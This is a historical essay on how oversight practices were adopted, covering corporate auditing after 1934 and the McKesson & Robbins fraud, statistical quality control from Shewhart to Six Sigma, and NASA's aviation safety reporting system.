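The Senate first planned to have government auditors audit company accounts. Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, persuaded the committee to use private auditors instead. When Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." He had to tell the committee twice that 85 percent of companies on the Exchange already had independent audits, and the chairman then hurried him along. Wiesen concludes that the senators decided easily because they knew little about auditing.

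Carter had an interest in a high figure, but later counts support him. In samples of 333 and 508 companies on the Exchange, the economist George Benston found that 82 percent had audits in 1926 and 94 percent in 1934. The SEC Historical Society's *1930's New Foundations* gives more than 90 percent for 1933. Bourveau and colleagues, whose sample also includes companies on smaller exchanges and companies not listed on any exchange, estimate that the 1934 requirement raised the share with audits by at most 8 percentage points. Of every 100 public companies, about 80 already had audits and the law added no more than eight.

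Going by these figures, the law extended an existing practice to the remaining companies. Some companies may have hired auditors in 1932 and 1933 because they expected a law, but that cannot explain Benston's figure for 1926, three years before the stock market crash that prompted the legislation.

It is harder to tell whether the last few percent mattered. Bourveau and colleagues compared companies that the law forced to have audits with companies that already had them, and found no significant difference in how their market value or ease of trading changed. Binz and Graham instead compared companies by whether they had published their sales before the law. The share that kept sales secret fell from 41 percent in 1933 to 6 percent in 1938. After 1934, share prices responded more to earnings surprises, and the increase was larger for companies that had kept their sales secret. Zhao, Li and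 Xu (2026), in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, found that share prices also became steadier at the companies with the poorest disclosure. The extra fall in volatility was about 10 percent, though it was smaller on a cruder measure.

These results are compatible because a company could have an auditor and still hide its sales. Even among the companies that disclosed least, only 22 percent had no audit in 1933, according to Zhao and colleagues. The law probably worked mostly by forcing companies to disclose more and by punishing those that misled investors. The Exchange had been unable to do either. Its listing committee stayed at eight members and a small staff while new listings rose from 300 in 1926 to 759 in the first nine months of 1929. By June 1938 the SEC had started 290 cases, and courts had issued permanent injunctions against 486 firms and individuals.

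### McKesson and Robbins

The SEC also had the power to write audit rules, but at first it left them to the profession. Time reported that in December 1938 investigators found that about a quarter of the $87 million of assets at McKesson and Robbins, a drug company, existed only on paper. The company's head, F. Donald Coster, was an impostor named Philip Musica. He had invented a trade in crude drugs, which the company supposedly bought from five Canadian suppliers and left with them until it found a customer. The imaginary stock came to $18 million, according to Time's *After McKesson's*.

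Price Waterhouse, the largest audit firm in the country, had approved these accounts for years. When it took on the client in 1924, it agreed not to inspect the stock or write to the debtors, according to Baxter's *McKesson & Robbins* (1999). It did collect other evidence. The five suppliers mailed letters straight to its offices confirming how much stock they held, and a firm called Manning & Company, which supposedly held money for McKesson, supplied monthly statements that were apparently forged (American Institute of Accountants, 1939). Coster made sure that the paperwork was excellent. When one Price Waterhouse man heard that the crude drugs did not exist, he protested that this was "the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. Because the goods did not exist, no breakages or late deliveries spoiled the department's records. Coster had used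 the audits to win the backing of respectable bankers.

Auditors already knew how to check stock and debts directly. The SEC found that the profession generally recommended both checks and auditors often made them, but neither was compulsory. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) printed a letter from an accountant in Georgia, who asked why auditors spent so much time on perhaps $3 million of cash and almost none on $40 million of stock. It also printed one from an accountant in Ohio, who warned that if the SEC began to examine listed companies itself, independent auditing would be finished.

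The Institute's council adopted new rules in May 1939, five months after the scandal broke, and published a final version in October. If stock was a material part of the accounts, the auditor now had to attend the stock count wherever this was "practicable and reasonable". He also had to write to debtors if they owed a significant sum. For goods in outside warehouses, a letter from the warehouse was still enough, but he had to inquire further if the amount was significant. This rule directly addressed Coster's trick, because letters from supposed suppliers had been the proof that the drugs existed.

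The Institute conceded reluctantly. In the same document, it insisted that the old methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions" and warned of extra expense. It also doubted that the profession had enough people to attend every count on December 31, and wanted more companies to end their financial year at other times. The auditors were the insiders here, since the SEC was examining their work. Fear of government examiners probably did more to change that work than decades of recommendations had.

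### Who pays the auditor

Carter's answer to Barkley did not mention that the company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now regulates American auditors, reminds them in *The Importance of Auditing and Audit Regulation to the Capital Markets* that the Supreme Court called their work a "public watchdog" function and demanded total independence from the client.

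Suppose an audit earns a firm $1 million, and the client will leave unless the auditor approves a false profit. If there is a 5 percent chance that the truth will come out and cost the firm $40 million in damages and lost business, approving the profit has an expected cost of $2 million. Even a firm that cares only about money will refuse and lose the $1 million. But if the firm also sells the client $3 million of consulting, refusing costs $4 million, so the firm would make more money by approving.

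Most proposed remedies change one of these numbers. Lawsuits and damage to reputation raise the $40 million, public inspection raises the 5 percent, and a ban on consulting removes the $3 million. Audit committees of company directors take the choice of auditor away from the managers who might make the threat. Rotation replaces individual auditors before they become too close to the client.

Lawsuits had a mixed effect. In 1926 a lender called Ultramares sued the audit firm Touche Niven over accounts that had overstated what customers owed. In the early 1930s New York's highest court decided that outsiders could sue an auditor for fraud or gross negligence, but not ordinary negligence. The 1933 Act then made auditors liable to investors in new securities for ordinary negligence. Audit reports became about 50 percent longer around this time, but Bourveau and colleagues found no clear change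 in how long audits took. Auditors also promised less in their reports, giving an opinion on whether a company's accounts followed accepted principles instead of vouching for its financial position.

The evidence for reputation is stronger. Before the 1934 law, companies tended to hire auditors with many clients, who had more to lose from a scandal and depended less on any one fee. This preference was, if anything, weaker after 1934, which may mean that some companies forced to buy an audit cared less about its quality. Still, Price Waterhouse, which had more clients than any other auditor, missed Coster's fraud.

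The PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship* traces the case for audit committees to the 1940s and the SEC's investigation of McKesson. Enron, a Texas energy company, had an audit committee, yet it hid debts in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so the threat to its reputation had been real, but that threat had not been enough to prevent the scandal.

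Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to set audit standards and inspect audit firms. EY (2017), one of the largest audit firms, lists the other main changes. The Act barred auditors from selling certain other services to a company they audit, and required the company's audit committee to approve the rest in advance. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand it over after five years instead of seven, although the firm can keep the client and the fee.

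It is hard to tell how well this works, because frauds that audits deter leave no trace. Williams (2021) argues in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* that auditors have failed repeatedly under a long series of overseers, including the PCAOB. In one of the best-known later failures, EY's German auditors did not detect that cash reported by the payments company Wirecard was missing. Cash was the item that the Georgia accountant thought auditors checked most. Wirecard was mostly outside the reach of the American law, so its collapse is better evidence about auditing in general than about Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act also left companies paying their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an overseer like the PCAOB for auditors of AI companies, and for other ways to pay those auditors.

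### Auditing as ritual

Since the early 1980s, audits have spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power attributed this to political demands for accountability and doubted that the audits gave the public much real control. Auditors often cannot judge a lesson or an operation, so they examine the organization's own system for checking its work. The organization then learns to produce records that suit an auditor, and people take comfort from the result whether or not the work has improved. Power observed that when an audit fails, people tend to demand more audits and seldom ask whether auditing was the right tool.

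This is close to surface adoption, and Coster's crude drug department was an extreme case, with perfect records of business that did not exist. Some findings of Bourveau and colleagues also fit. Around 1934, audit reports lost much of their company-specific content and came to cover the same few topics. The share of companies with audits also tended to rise after corporate scandals. Bourveau and colleagues take this as a sign that investors valued the reassurance, while on Power's argument it would be a habit that continues despite failure. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), he answers critics of the book with a model of how such effects persist, built around the audit trail, the record an organization keeps so that others can check it.

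Power's criticism is weaker for company accounts than for teaching or medicine. After 1939 auditors went to the warehouse, and shareholders had money at stake in what they found there. Unlike teaching audits, company accounts also influenced investors' trades, since share prices responded more strongly to earnings after 1934.

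## Statistical quality control, 1924 to the 1990s

Statistical quality control is a set of methods for judging from small samples whether goods are acceptable and whether the machines that make them need attention. Factories use samples because checking every bolt or telephone part would cost too much. A control chart tracks a process while it runs, and acceptance sampling helps a buyer decide whether to take a finished batch. The Bell System, the group of companies that ran most American telephone service, developed both in the 1920s.

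Statistical quality control most obviously threatened foremen and inspectors, who had always judged quality by experience. It also threatened senior managers more than they first realized, because control charts often showed that defects came from decisions only managers could change.

### Shewhart's chart

Around 1920 Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment, found that repeatedly adjusting a machine could make its output less consistent, according to the mathematics history site MacTutor. Suppose a machine cuts rods that average 10.00 mm across, with a standard deviation (σ, a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.02 mm. One rod comes out at 10.02 mm by chance, and the operator turns the machine down by 0.02 mm. The next rod then has its own random error plus the unneeded correction. If he does this after every rod, σ rises to about 0.028 mm. But if the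 tool has slipped and he leaves it alone, every later rod will be wrong.

The company gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, a physicist, who sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, by the US standards agency NIST. Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Chance causes are the many small influences always present, such as play in the bearings. An assignable cause is something specific that a person can find and fix, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of steel. In *Quality Control* (1927), he called a product controlled when it varied no more than chance causes would explain.

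The chart tells the operator when to look for an assignable cause. Every hour or so he measures a few items and plots their average between two limits:

Control limits = mean ± 3σ/√n

Here n is the number of items in each sample. Averages vary less than single items because high and low values partly cancel out. With samples of four rods, σ/√n is 0.02/2, or 0.01 mm, so the limits are 9.97 and 10.03 mm. An average of 10.04 mm is therefore a reason to stop the machine, even though a single rod of 10.04 mm is not unusual.

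The multiple of three balances false alarms against missed faults. If the measurements follow the usual bell-shaped curve, a machine that is working properly gives a false alarm about once in 370 samples. If the tool slips by 0.03 mm, the next sample has an even chance of falling outside the limits. A slip of 0.01 mm would go unnoticed for more than forty samples on average. Narrower limits would reveal it sooner but would more often send people looking for faults that did not exist.

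A process can be in control and still produce many unusable parts. If the customer can use only rods between 9.98 and 10.02 mm, about a third of the rods from this machine will fail even though every point on the chart is inside the limits. The operator cannot fix this by being more careful, so the factory needs a better machine or a customer with looser requirements.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who popularized Shewhart's ideas, made this point the center of his teaching. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he argued that simple statistics could measure how much of the trouble came from causes that only management could act on. He liked to demonstrate this by having volunteers dip a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, a fifth of them red, and counting each red bead drawn as a defect. The average is 10 red beads per draw, with control limits of about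 1.5 and 18.5. One volunteer may draw 5 and another 15 by luck alone, so a manager who promotes the first and scolds the second is responding to chance.

Workers had gone on strike against the stopwatch because it gave managers a reason to demand more from them. The control chart could protect workers from unfair blame, but only by directing the blame at someone more senior.

### Fifty items from the batch

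Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on the buyer's problem. Suppose a buyer receives a lot of several thousand fuses, tests 50 at random, and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. If a share p of the fuses is defective, the chance of accepting the lot is

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49

where the first term is the chance of finding no defects and the second is the chance of finding exactly one.

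| Defective fuses in the lot | Chance that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 8% | 8% |

The supplier will have 9 in 100 good lots sent back, and the buyer will accept 8 in 100 very bad ones. A larger sample reduces both risks but costs more, especially when testing a fuse destroys it. Dodge and Romig also devised double sampling, in which the inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive.

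The consultancy site Managers-Net reports that for many years the control chart "did not take at all" at Western Electric's huge Hawthorne works near Chicago, where sampling inspection seemed more practical. Sampling made the existing job of inspection cheaper, while using the chart required production departments to change how they ran their machines.

The Bell System had an unusually strong reason to persist with the new methods, because the same group of companies made and repaired the telephones and so paid for its own defects. Miranti's *Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929* (2005) connects the methods with Bell's need to certify that its equipment was reliable and to provide economical service.

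### Engineers and the laws of chance

Few American firms outside the Bell System adopted the methods, although Shewhart published a full account of them in 1931 and he and his colleagues promoted them through engineering societies. In 1937 Harold Freeman, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found only about a dozen mass-production industries that used them in normal operation.

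Freeman blamed the beliefs of production engineers and the scarcity of statisticians with the right training. The engineers believed that their job was to improve their methods until no important variation remained, and that the laws of chance had no place in scientific manufacturing. Many also said that their own plant was different.

The engineers were partly right, because better machines do reduce σ. They were wrong to think they could reduce it to zero, and accepting a permanent rate of defects must have felt like admitting failure. The objection "my plant is different" would apply to any measure, so it deserves less weight. British industry adopted the methods faster and was already using them for coal, textiles, spectacle glass, lamps and chemicals.

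### The army as customer

In December 1940 the War Department asked the American Standards Association for standards on statistical quality control. Hunter's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940* reproduces an official history of the committee that wrote them. Dodge chaired the committee, whose members included Deming, men from General Electric and a carpet company, and an army ordnance officer. They finished the first two standards by May 1941 and a third, on using control charts during production, in 1942.

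Purchasing rules gave manufacturers a reason to read control charts. In 1942 Bell engineers completed sampling tables for the Army Ordnance Department, which bought weapons and ammunition. The tables set an acceptable quality level for each product. If a supplier's lots were worse than this level, inspection automatically became stricter, and the supplier bore the cost of returned lots.

In the fuse example, the army already returns 72 of every 100 lots to a supplier with 5 percent defects. If it then accepts a lot only when all 50 test items are good, it returns 92. The supplier now needs a way to find out what is wrong with his machines, so the army does not have to order him to keep control charts.

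The training grew out of a 1942 letter to Washington in which W. Allen Wallis, a statistician at Stanford University, offered help on behalf of several colleagues. Deming, then at the Census Bureau, replied with a proposal for short courses for engineers, according to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). Stanford held the first course that summer, and the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, later started its own. Biographies of Deming commonly put the total trained at about 31,000 people.

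ASQ's *Eugene L. Grant*, a profile of a Stanford engineering professor who taught in the courses, describes one-day meetings that the organizers held every six weeks after each course. Former students reported what had worked in their factories, and their stories led other plants to try the same methods. These reports therefore helped spread the methods, alongside the purchaser requirement.

In 1943 Grant tried to win over an official at the War Production Board who could have encouraged firms to send people. The official refused, saying that taking busy employees away for eight days on such a useless venture would interfere with the war. Ten years later Grant conceded that this view might have been more reasonable than his own. The professors had faith that the methods would work in many kinds of factory, but in 1943 they had only limited evidence from industry.

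Better evidence did not appear until May 1945, when the board issued the first of its printed quality control reports, Fizzell's *Introduction of statistical quality control at Illinois Testing Laboratories* (1945), and restricted it to official use. *Statistical quality control at Lockheed*, by Crawford and Hammer (1945), followed in September, after Japan had surrendered. Such reports also came from plants that had tried the methods and had results to report. Some histories cite the growth of military aircraft production, from 6,000 planes in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943, but the government was also pouring money and workers into aircraft factories, so the increase is weak evidence for the effect of control charts.

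An officer's objection that weapons tests were wasteful also led to a better method of sampling. A standard test could require thousands of rounds, and the officer remarked to Wallis that an experienced man could often tell after a few hundred that a new shell was much better or worse than expected. He asked for a rule that would say when to stop. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman, who were then working together in a research group at Columbia University, took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald doubted at first that such a test could beat the existing ones, but two days later he telephoned to say that it could. In his method, called sequential analysis, the tester reviews the evidence after each result and stops as soon as it is strong enough either way.

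### After the contracts ended

Former students of the wartime courses formed local societies, and in 1946 seventeen of these merged into the American Society for Quality Control, now called ASQ. Grant's textbook, published the same year, eventually sold more than 260,000 copies.

Even so, many companies that went back to civilian goods stopped using the methods. *Management Methods for Quality Improvement Based on Statistical Process Control* (Houston, Shettel-Neuber and Sheposh, 1986), a study for the US Navy, attributed the decline to the fall in military demand. Many of the women who had worked in wartime inspection departments left, and veterans without the training replaced them. With much of Europe's industry in ruins, manufacturers could also sell everything they made, so a lower defect rate would have won them few extra customers.

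Statistical methods remained in use despite the decline. *The Practice of Quality Control* (Dalton, 1953), in Scientific American, described the statistical analysis of manufacturing as having become a powerful tool. *Quality Control* (Dertien, 1958), by a navy commander, reported that sampling was standard in the Defense Department's acceptance inspections, but that many plants still hesitated to install statistical methods. Dertien thought managers did not understand the principles because most of the books were full of higher mathematics. The military had kept acceptance sampling, which protected it as a buyer, while many manufacturers had dropped or never adopted the methods that would have improved their machines.

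Deming blamed the courses for teaching engineers but not their bosses. He later recalled that companies set up quality control departments whose staff plotted charts, looked at them and filed them. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971), he wrote that the statistical control of quality was "a system, not a bag of techniques". Deming earned much of his living by advising companies, so it suited him to stress the role of senior managers. But filing charts without acting on them is a clear case of surface adoption, and engineers can do little with a chart if they lack the authority to stop a production line or buy a new machine.

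### Japan's exporters

Japanese manufacturers had much less to lose. American bombing had destroyed most of the factories of Sumitomo Electric, a large cable maker, and its workforce had fallen from 15,000 to 5,000. Japan needed exports to pay for imports, but foreigners considered its goods cheap and shoddy. According to the historian Akiko Sato, the economic section of the American occupation therefore wanted better quality to raise exports.

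The occupation began with telephones and radios, which it needed to communicate with the population. Its communications section borrowed engineers from the Bell System, and one of them was teaching quality control at the electronics company NEC in 1948. In 1949 Homer Sarasohn, a radio engineer, and Charles Protzman, of Western Electric, spent two and a half months writing a management course for the heads of Japanese communications companies, and taught it only twice.

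*New Evidence on the Origins of Quality Circles* (Ellis, Found and colleagues, 2019) draws on the letters of Benzaemon Inoue, an engineer at Sumitomo Electric who took up the course. After the Americans left, he and a manager from Mitsubishi Electric had it translated and taught it to several hundred companies. Inoue gave about 250 of the lectures and chaired the Osaka committee that ran the course for twenty years. He called it the "light that illuminated everything", but thought that the technical staff needed its lessons on quality more than the company presidents, who were the only people who could attend.

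The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers, a private association, was already interested in Shewhart's work when its general secretary, Kenichi Koyanagi, invited Deming, who arrived in June 1950. Deming taught statistical methods to hundreds of engineers and academics, but because of what had happened in America he also insisted on speaking to the heads of companies. He told them that better quality would reduce waste and rework, which would lower costs and win markets. When he declined the royalties on his lectures, the union used the money to create the Deming Prize in 1951. A company could now gain prestige by letting outsiders examine how it controlled quality.

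Joseph Juran, who had begun his career at the Hawthorne works, visited Japan in 1954 and taught executives and middle managers to set goals for quality, plan how to meet them and review the results, as they already did with money. The Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa credited the visit with turning quality control from a specialty of engineers into a concern of the whole company.

Japanese companies then handed some of the measurement to the workers themselves. In a quality circle, a foreman and his workers meet to study defects in their own work and suggest remedies. The usual account dates the first circles to 1962, but Ellis and colleagues argue that Sumitomo Electric had them earlier and won the Deming Prize that year because of them. Sumitomo's most important method was a suggestion system, which it had added to Taylor's methods. Inoue thought workers took part willingly because they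 felt the kind of loyalty to the company that their ancestors had felt to a clan. They may also have done so because a worker who plots his own chart, and whose boss uses it to fix the machine, has less to fear from measurement than a worker timed by somebody else.

### A dispute over credit

ASQ's *W. Edwards Deming* quotes Deming recalling that in 1950 he was the only man in Japan who believed in its industry. He had predicted that Japanese companies would capture world markets within five years, and he said they did it in four. The four-year claim is hard to accept, because Japanese cars and televisions did not take a large share of the American market until the 1970s. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (Deming, 1969), he wrote that no amount of knowledge among engineers and statisticians could replace management.

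Juran thought the Japanese would have become world leaders in quality even if he and Deming had stayed at home, though perhaps a little later. Fisher, in *Homer Sarasohn and American Involvement in the Evolution of Quality Management*, makes the case for Sarasohn and notes how little historians agree about who did what. Inoue admired the Sarasohn course but believed that Deming and Juran had more effect on quality. The historians Wada and Tsutsui rate the course less highly than Inoue did. Inoue was writing some thirty years after the events, and Ellis and colleagues warn that his letters may be biased. Leitner (1999), in *Japan's post-war economic success*, finds it difficult to separate Deming's influence from everything else happening in the country.

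Deming gave much the same message in Japan and the United States, but for decades only Japanese managers acted on it. His lectures therefore can't fully explain the difference, although they may have shaped what Japanese managers did once they wanted to improve. The difference fits the Center for Global Development's prediction that managers welcome testing when the alternative is closure. Japanese companies that had lost their factories and reputations had little more to lose from a chart that showed defects. The practice grew most after the occupation, which had sponsored it, ended.

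### Sixty-three defects per hundred

American manufacturers noticed the result when they lost customers to Japanese competitors. History of Information concludes that only this competition made them take up the methods aggressively. Drivers who bought small Japanese cars to save fuel in the 1970s found that the cars also broke down less often. In 1980 the NBC documentary "If Japan Can, Why Can't We?" made Deming famous in his own country at the age of 79.

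The clearest comparison came from room air conditioners. David Garvin of Harvard Business School visited almost every American plant and several Japanese ones in 1981 and 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported his findings in August 1983. The median American manufacturer had 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, and the median Japanese manufacturer had less than one. Japanese machines also did almost 17 times better on first-year warranty service calls.

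Garvin found similar assembly lines in both countries and attributed the gap to many small habits. Japanese plants reviewed their defect data every day, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Most Japanese supervisors said their plant's top priority was quality, while most American supervisors said it was meeting the production schedule. Japanese repair reports reached the factory within a month, but American ones were vague and could take a year.

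The American manufacturers disputed the figures. An executive at Friedrich did not believe that Japanese quality was any higher. Irwin Hersh of Emerson Quiet Kool objected that companies defined defects differently, and that his own company counted paint dots and crooked labels as defects. This was a fair criticism of the assembly-line counts, but it does little to explain the gap in service calls, because customers do not call a repairman about paint dots.

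Some companies were changing even as their rivals denied the problem. Ben Covey, whose plant at Belding made air conditioners for three well-known brands, said of its reject data, "we used to collect and file". Japanese competition gave the plant a reason to use the data, and it began putting the figures into a computer and reviewing them every day. It also began rating its suppliers by the share of their parts it rejected, and had dropped one.

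In 1974 Motorola sold a television factory near Chicago to the Japanese company Matsushita. Juran reported that within a few years defects there fell from at least 150 per 100 sets to about four, with largely the same workforce. The improvement came from different managers, equipment and designs, which is consistent with Deming's bead experiment.

### Ford, Motorola and a prize

Ford hired Deming as a consultant in the early 1980s and adopted the slogan "Quality Is Job 1". It found that drivers preferred cars with transmissions made by its Japanese partner, Mazda, to cars with transmissions made by Ford, though both companies worked from the same drawings. When engineers took samples apart, they found that Ford's parts were within the permitted limits, but Mazda's varied much less and wore better. Inspection could not have revealed the difference, since every part would have passed.

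Ford trained its own staff and its suppliers in statistical methods, much as the War Department had done, and began to choose suppliers partly by their quality records. Competitive pressure on one large company thus became a requirement for the hundreds of smaller ones that sold to it. Few of those parts makers competed directly with the Japanese, and many would probably have waited much longer to adopt the methods if Ford had not pushed them.

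The Navy had more trouble with its own shipyards. When Houston and colleagues visited nine private companies and six naval facilities in the mid-1980s, two carmakers had been using statistical process control for four years, but most of the naval facilities had barely begun or not started. The Navy bought from the lowest bidder instead of asking for statistical evidence of quality. It judged managers on short-term results and meeting schedules, and moved senior officers to new posts before a long program could take hold. Forty years earlier, the armed forces had spread the methods to private industry by rejecting bad lots, but no customer could threaten a naval shipyard in the same way.

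In 1987 Motorola adopted a target it called Six Sigma. If rods may differ from 10 mm by up to 0.06 mm and their standard deviation (σ) is 0.02 mm, the limits are three standard deviations from 10 mm. Motorola assumed that a process could drift by 1.5 standard deviations, which would make about 67,000 rods in a million fail. If the factory reduces σ to 0.01 mm, the limits are six standard deviations away, and a drift of 1.5 standard deviations makes only 3.4 rods in a million fail. Shewhart's chart kept a machine at its usual level of variation, whereas Motorola wanted to cut that variation by at least half.

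Congress created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1987, partly in imitation of the Deming Prize, and Motorola was among the first winners in 1988. Companies apply voluntarily. Outside examiners score their leadership, use of data and results, and send every applicant a report on its strengths and weaknesses. The public learns only the winners' names, so a company can ask for criticism without revealing that it failed to win. Motorola then told its suppliers that they should prepare to apply too, which made applying less voluntary for them.

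### Whether quality programs paid

By the early 1990s many American companies had a program of total quality management, which applied these ideas to every department, not just the factory. The name covered anything from daily use of defect data to a few posters and a training day. Studies disagree about whether these programs were profitable, partly because they define total quality management differently.

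In 1997, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal published a comparison of companies that had won quality awards with similar companies that had not. Over a ten-year period around the first award, the winners' operating income grew much faster. George Easton and Sherry Jarrell interviewed managers to identify companies with serious quality programs, and also found better financial results at those companies, especially the ones with the most advanced systems. Neither study was an experiment. Award judges look at a company's results, so winners tend to be companies that are already doing well. A well-run company may also be more likely both to do quality control properly and to make money for other reasons.

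Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein looked instead at large companies that the press linked with quality programs and other popular management techniques. These companies did no better financially than others, but they were more admired and their chief executives earned higher pay. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this, since the reputation came from having the practice, not from using it. Together, the studies suggest that serious use probably improved financial results and that the label alone did not. But managers whose pay rose with the label had little reason to care whether the practice was used seriously.

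Even a company that used quality control seriously could soon abandon it. In 1989 Florida Power & Light, an electric utility, became the first company outside Japan to win the Deming Prize, after years of preparation under its chief executive, John Hudiburg. Hudiburg retired soon afterwards. Employees told James Broadhead, who took over the quality program, that they spent too much time on its charts and paperwork and too little on customers, and he dismantled most of the program within about a year.

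## Incident reporting in aviation and peer review in nuclear power, 1974 to the 1990s

A factory that cuts thousands of rods a day has plenty of defects to plot on a chart. Airliners crash too rarely for that, so people who want to prevent crashes also study near misses, events that caused no harm but could have. Often only the pilots or controllers who made a mistake know about it, and pilots who admit breaking a rule can lose their licenses.

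Crashes are also poor sources of information about human error. William Reynard, a lawyer who directed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1980 to 1996 and was the lead author of NASA's 1986 history of it, observed in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots often die in accidents and so cannot help investigators. Those who survive may say little, because an admission could cost them or their employers heavily in court. After a near miss, the crew is alive and there is rarely anything to sue over.

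### A warning that stopped at United

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and gone down to 1,800 feet, an altitude safe only on a later part of the approach. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the accident investigators blamed confusion over the terms controllers used and a chart that showed the altitude limits badly.

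Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started a program that let crews report safety problems anonymously, and the pilots used it to describe the ambiguous chart. United warned its other pilots and notified the government. But no one had a reliable way to pass such a warning to other airlines, so it did not reach the crew of Flight 514.

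### Why pilots distrusted the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes American air safety rules, runs air traffic control and punishes pilots who break the rules. It had already tried to collect reports of near misses. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explained that before 1968 many pilots had kept quiet because they feared punishment. The agency therefore promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision. The promise stayed in force until the end of 1971.

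The offer did not win the pilots' trust. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, found that people who had taken part believed the FAA had failed to share the results and had manipulated or omitted some of the data. So when the FAA announced a broader reporting program in April 1975, most aviation organizations opposed it. Pilots and controllers would send reports to an office at FAA headquarters. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) waived punishment for people who reported within five days, but the form offered anonymity only "to the extent permitted by law". The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to an official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

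The FAA relented and turned to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. Researchers at NASA's Ames center in California were already studying human error in flying. The FAA then negotiated with the organizations of pilots, controllers and aircraft operators. The organizations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA promised to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

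The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA paid for it and granted immunity, NASA ran it, and a committee that included the unions and the industry advised NASA. The pilots had objected more to who collected the data than to the measurement itself, and they accepted the same measurement once NASA took over the collection.

### What happens to a report

A captain who misreads a clearance and levels off 1,000 feet too low, with no other aircraft nearby, can report the mistake to NASA. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who saw a hazard can also file reports. The top of the form has a strip for the captain's name and telephone number. Below it he describes the flight, what happened, why he thinks it happened and how to prevent it. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, he must now send the report within ten days of the violation,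 or of when he knew or should have known of it, to qualify for protection from penalties.

Someone at NASA with a legal or flying background first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached. It does not release the name in any other case. The same person also identifies urgent hazards but does not look for broken flying rules.

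An analyst with experience in the relevant kind of flying then studies the report and may telephone the captain. In 1979 the analysts wanted to call about 16 percent of the people who filed reports, and reached about 70 percent of those. The analyst tears off the strip, stamps it and mails it back. NASA keeps no copy, so the captain has the only proof that he filed. The analyst also removes anything that could identify other people, airlines or individual aircraft. Reynard wrote that the envelope also contained a letter of thanks, blank forms and the newsletter *Callback*. He believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

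Analysts are not allowed to check a report with other people. If it points to a hazard, they send an alert to someone who can investigate, such as the FAA or an airport, but they cannot order a repair. Billings, who worked on human error at Ames, reported that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months and sent out 130 alerts. Recipients answered 108 of them and were taking action in 70 cases. One early alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was slick in the rain, and others led to corrections of obsolete charts. According to NASA (2026), the reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential activities at critical stages of a flight.

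### The fight over immunity

The FAA gave people who reported incidents two kinds of protection. Use immunity means that the FAA cannot use the report as evidence in a disciplinary case. Transactional immunity means that the FAA will not penalize the event, even if it learns of the event from someone else. In 1976 both covered everyone involved. If the copilot reported the captain's altitude mistake, the FAA could not punish either of them, even if a controller had seen the mistake on radar.

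In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end transactional immunity. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 cases against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the reports had told the FAA almost nothing new.

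Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, examined the blocked cases. In about 28 percent, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40 percent, FAA inspectors had noted faults in the agency's own equipment or procedures. NASA's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries and found a matching report for only 175. Bond's complaint seems exaggerated given these figures, but Burton's objections did not apply to about a third of the blocked cases, and it is hard to defend a rule that protects a pilot because his copilot filed a report.

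Many pilots also misunderstood the proposal. Bond planned to keep the reports confidential, but the president of the pilots' union said people would stop giving information that the FAA could use to build a case against them. Burton had warned Bond that pilots who already distrusted the FAA might not notice the distinction.

The two sides reached a compromise that took effect in July 1979.

| | Before July 1979 | From July 1979 |
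|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved, whoever filed | Only the person who filed |
| Time to file | Normally 5 days | 10 days |
| Proof of filing | The FAA had to ask NASA within 45 days | The pilot must prove he filed, using the stamped strip |
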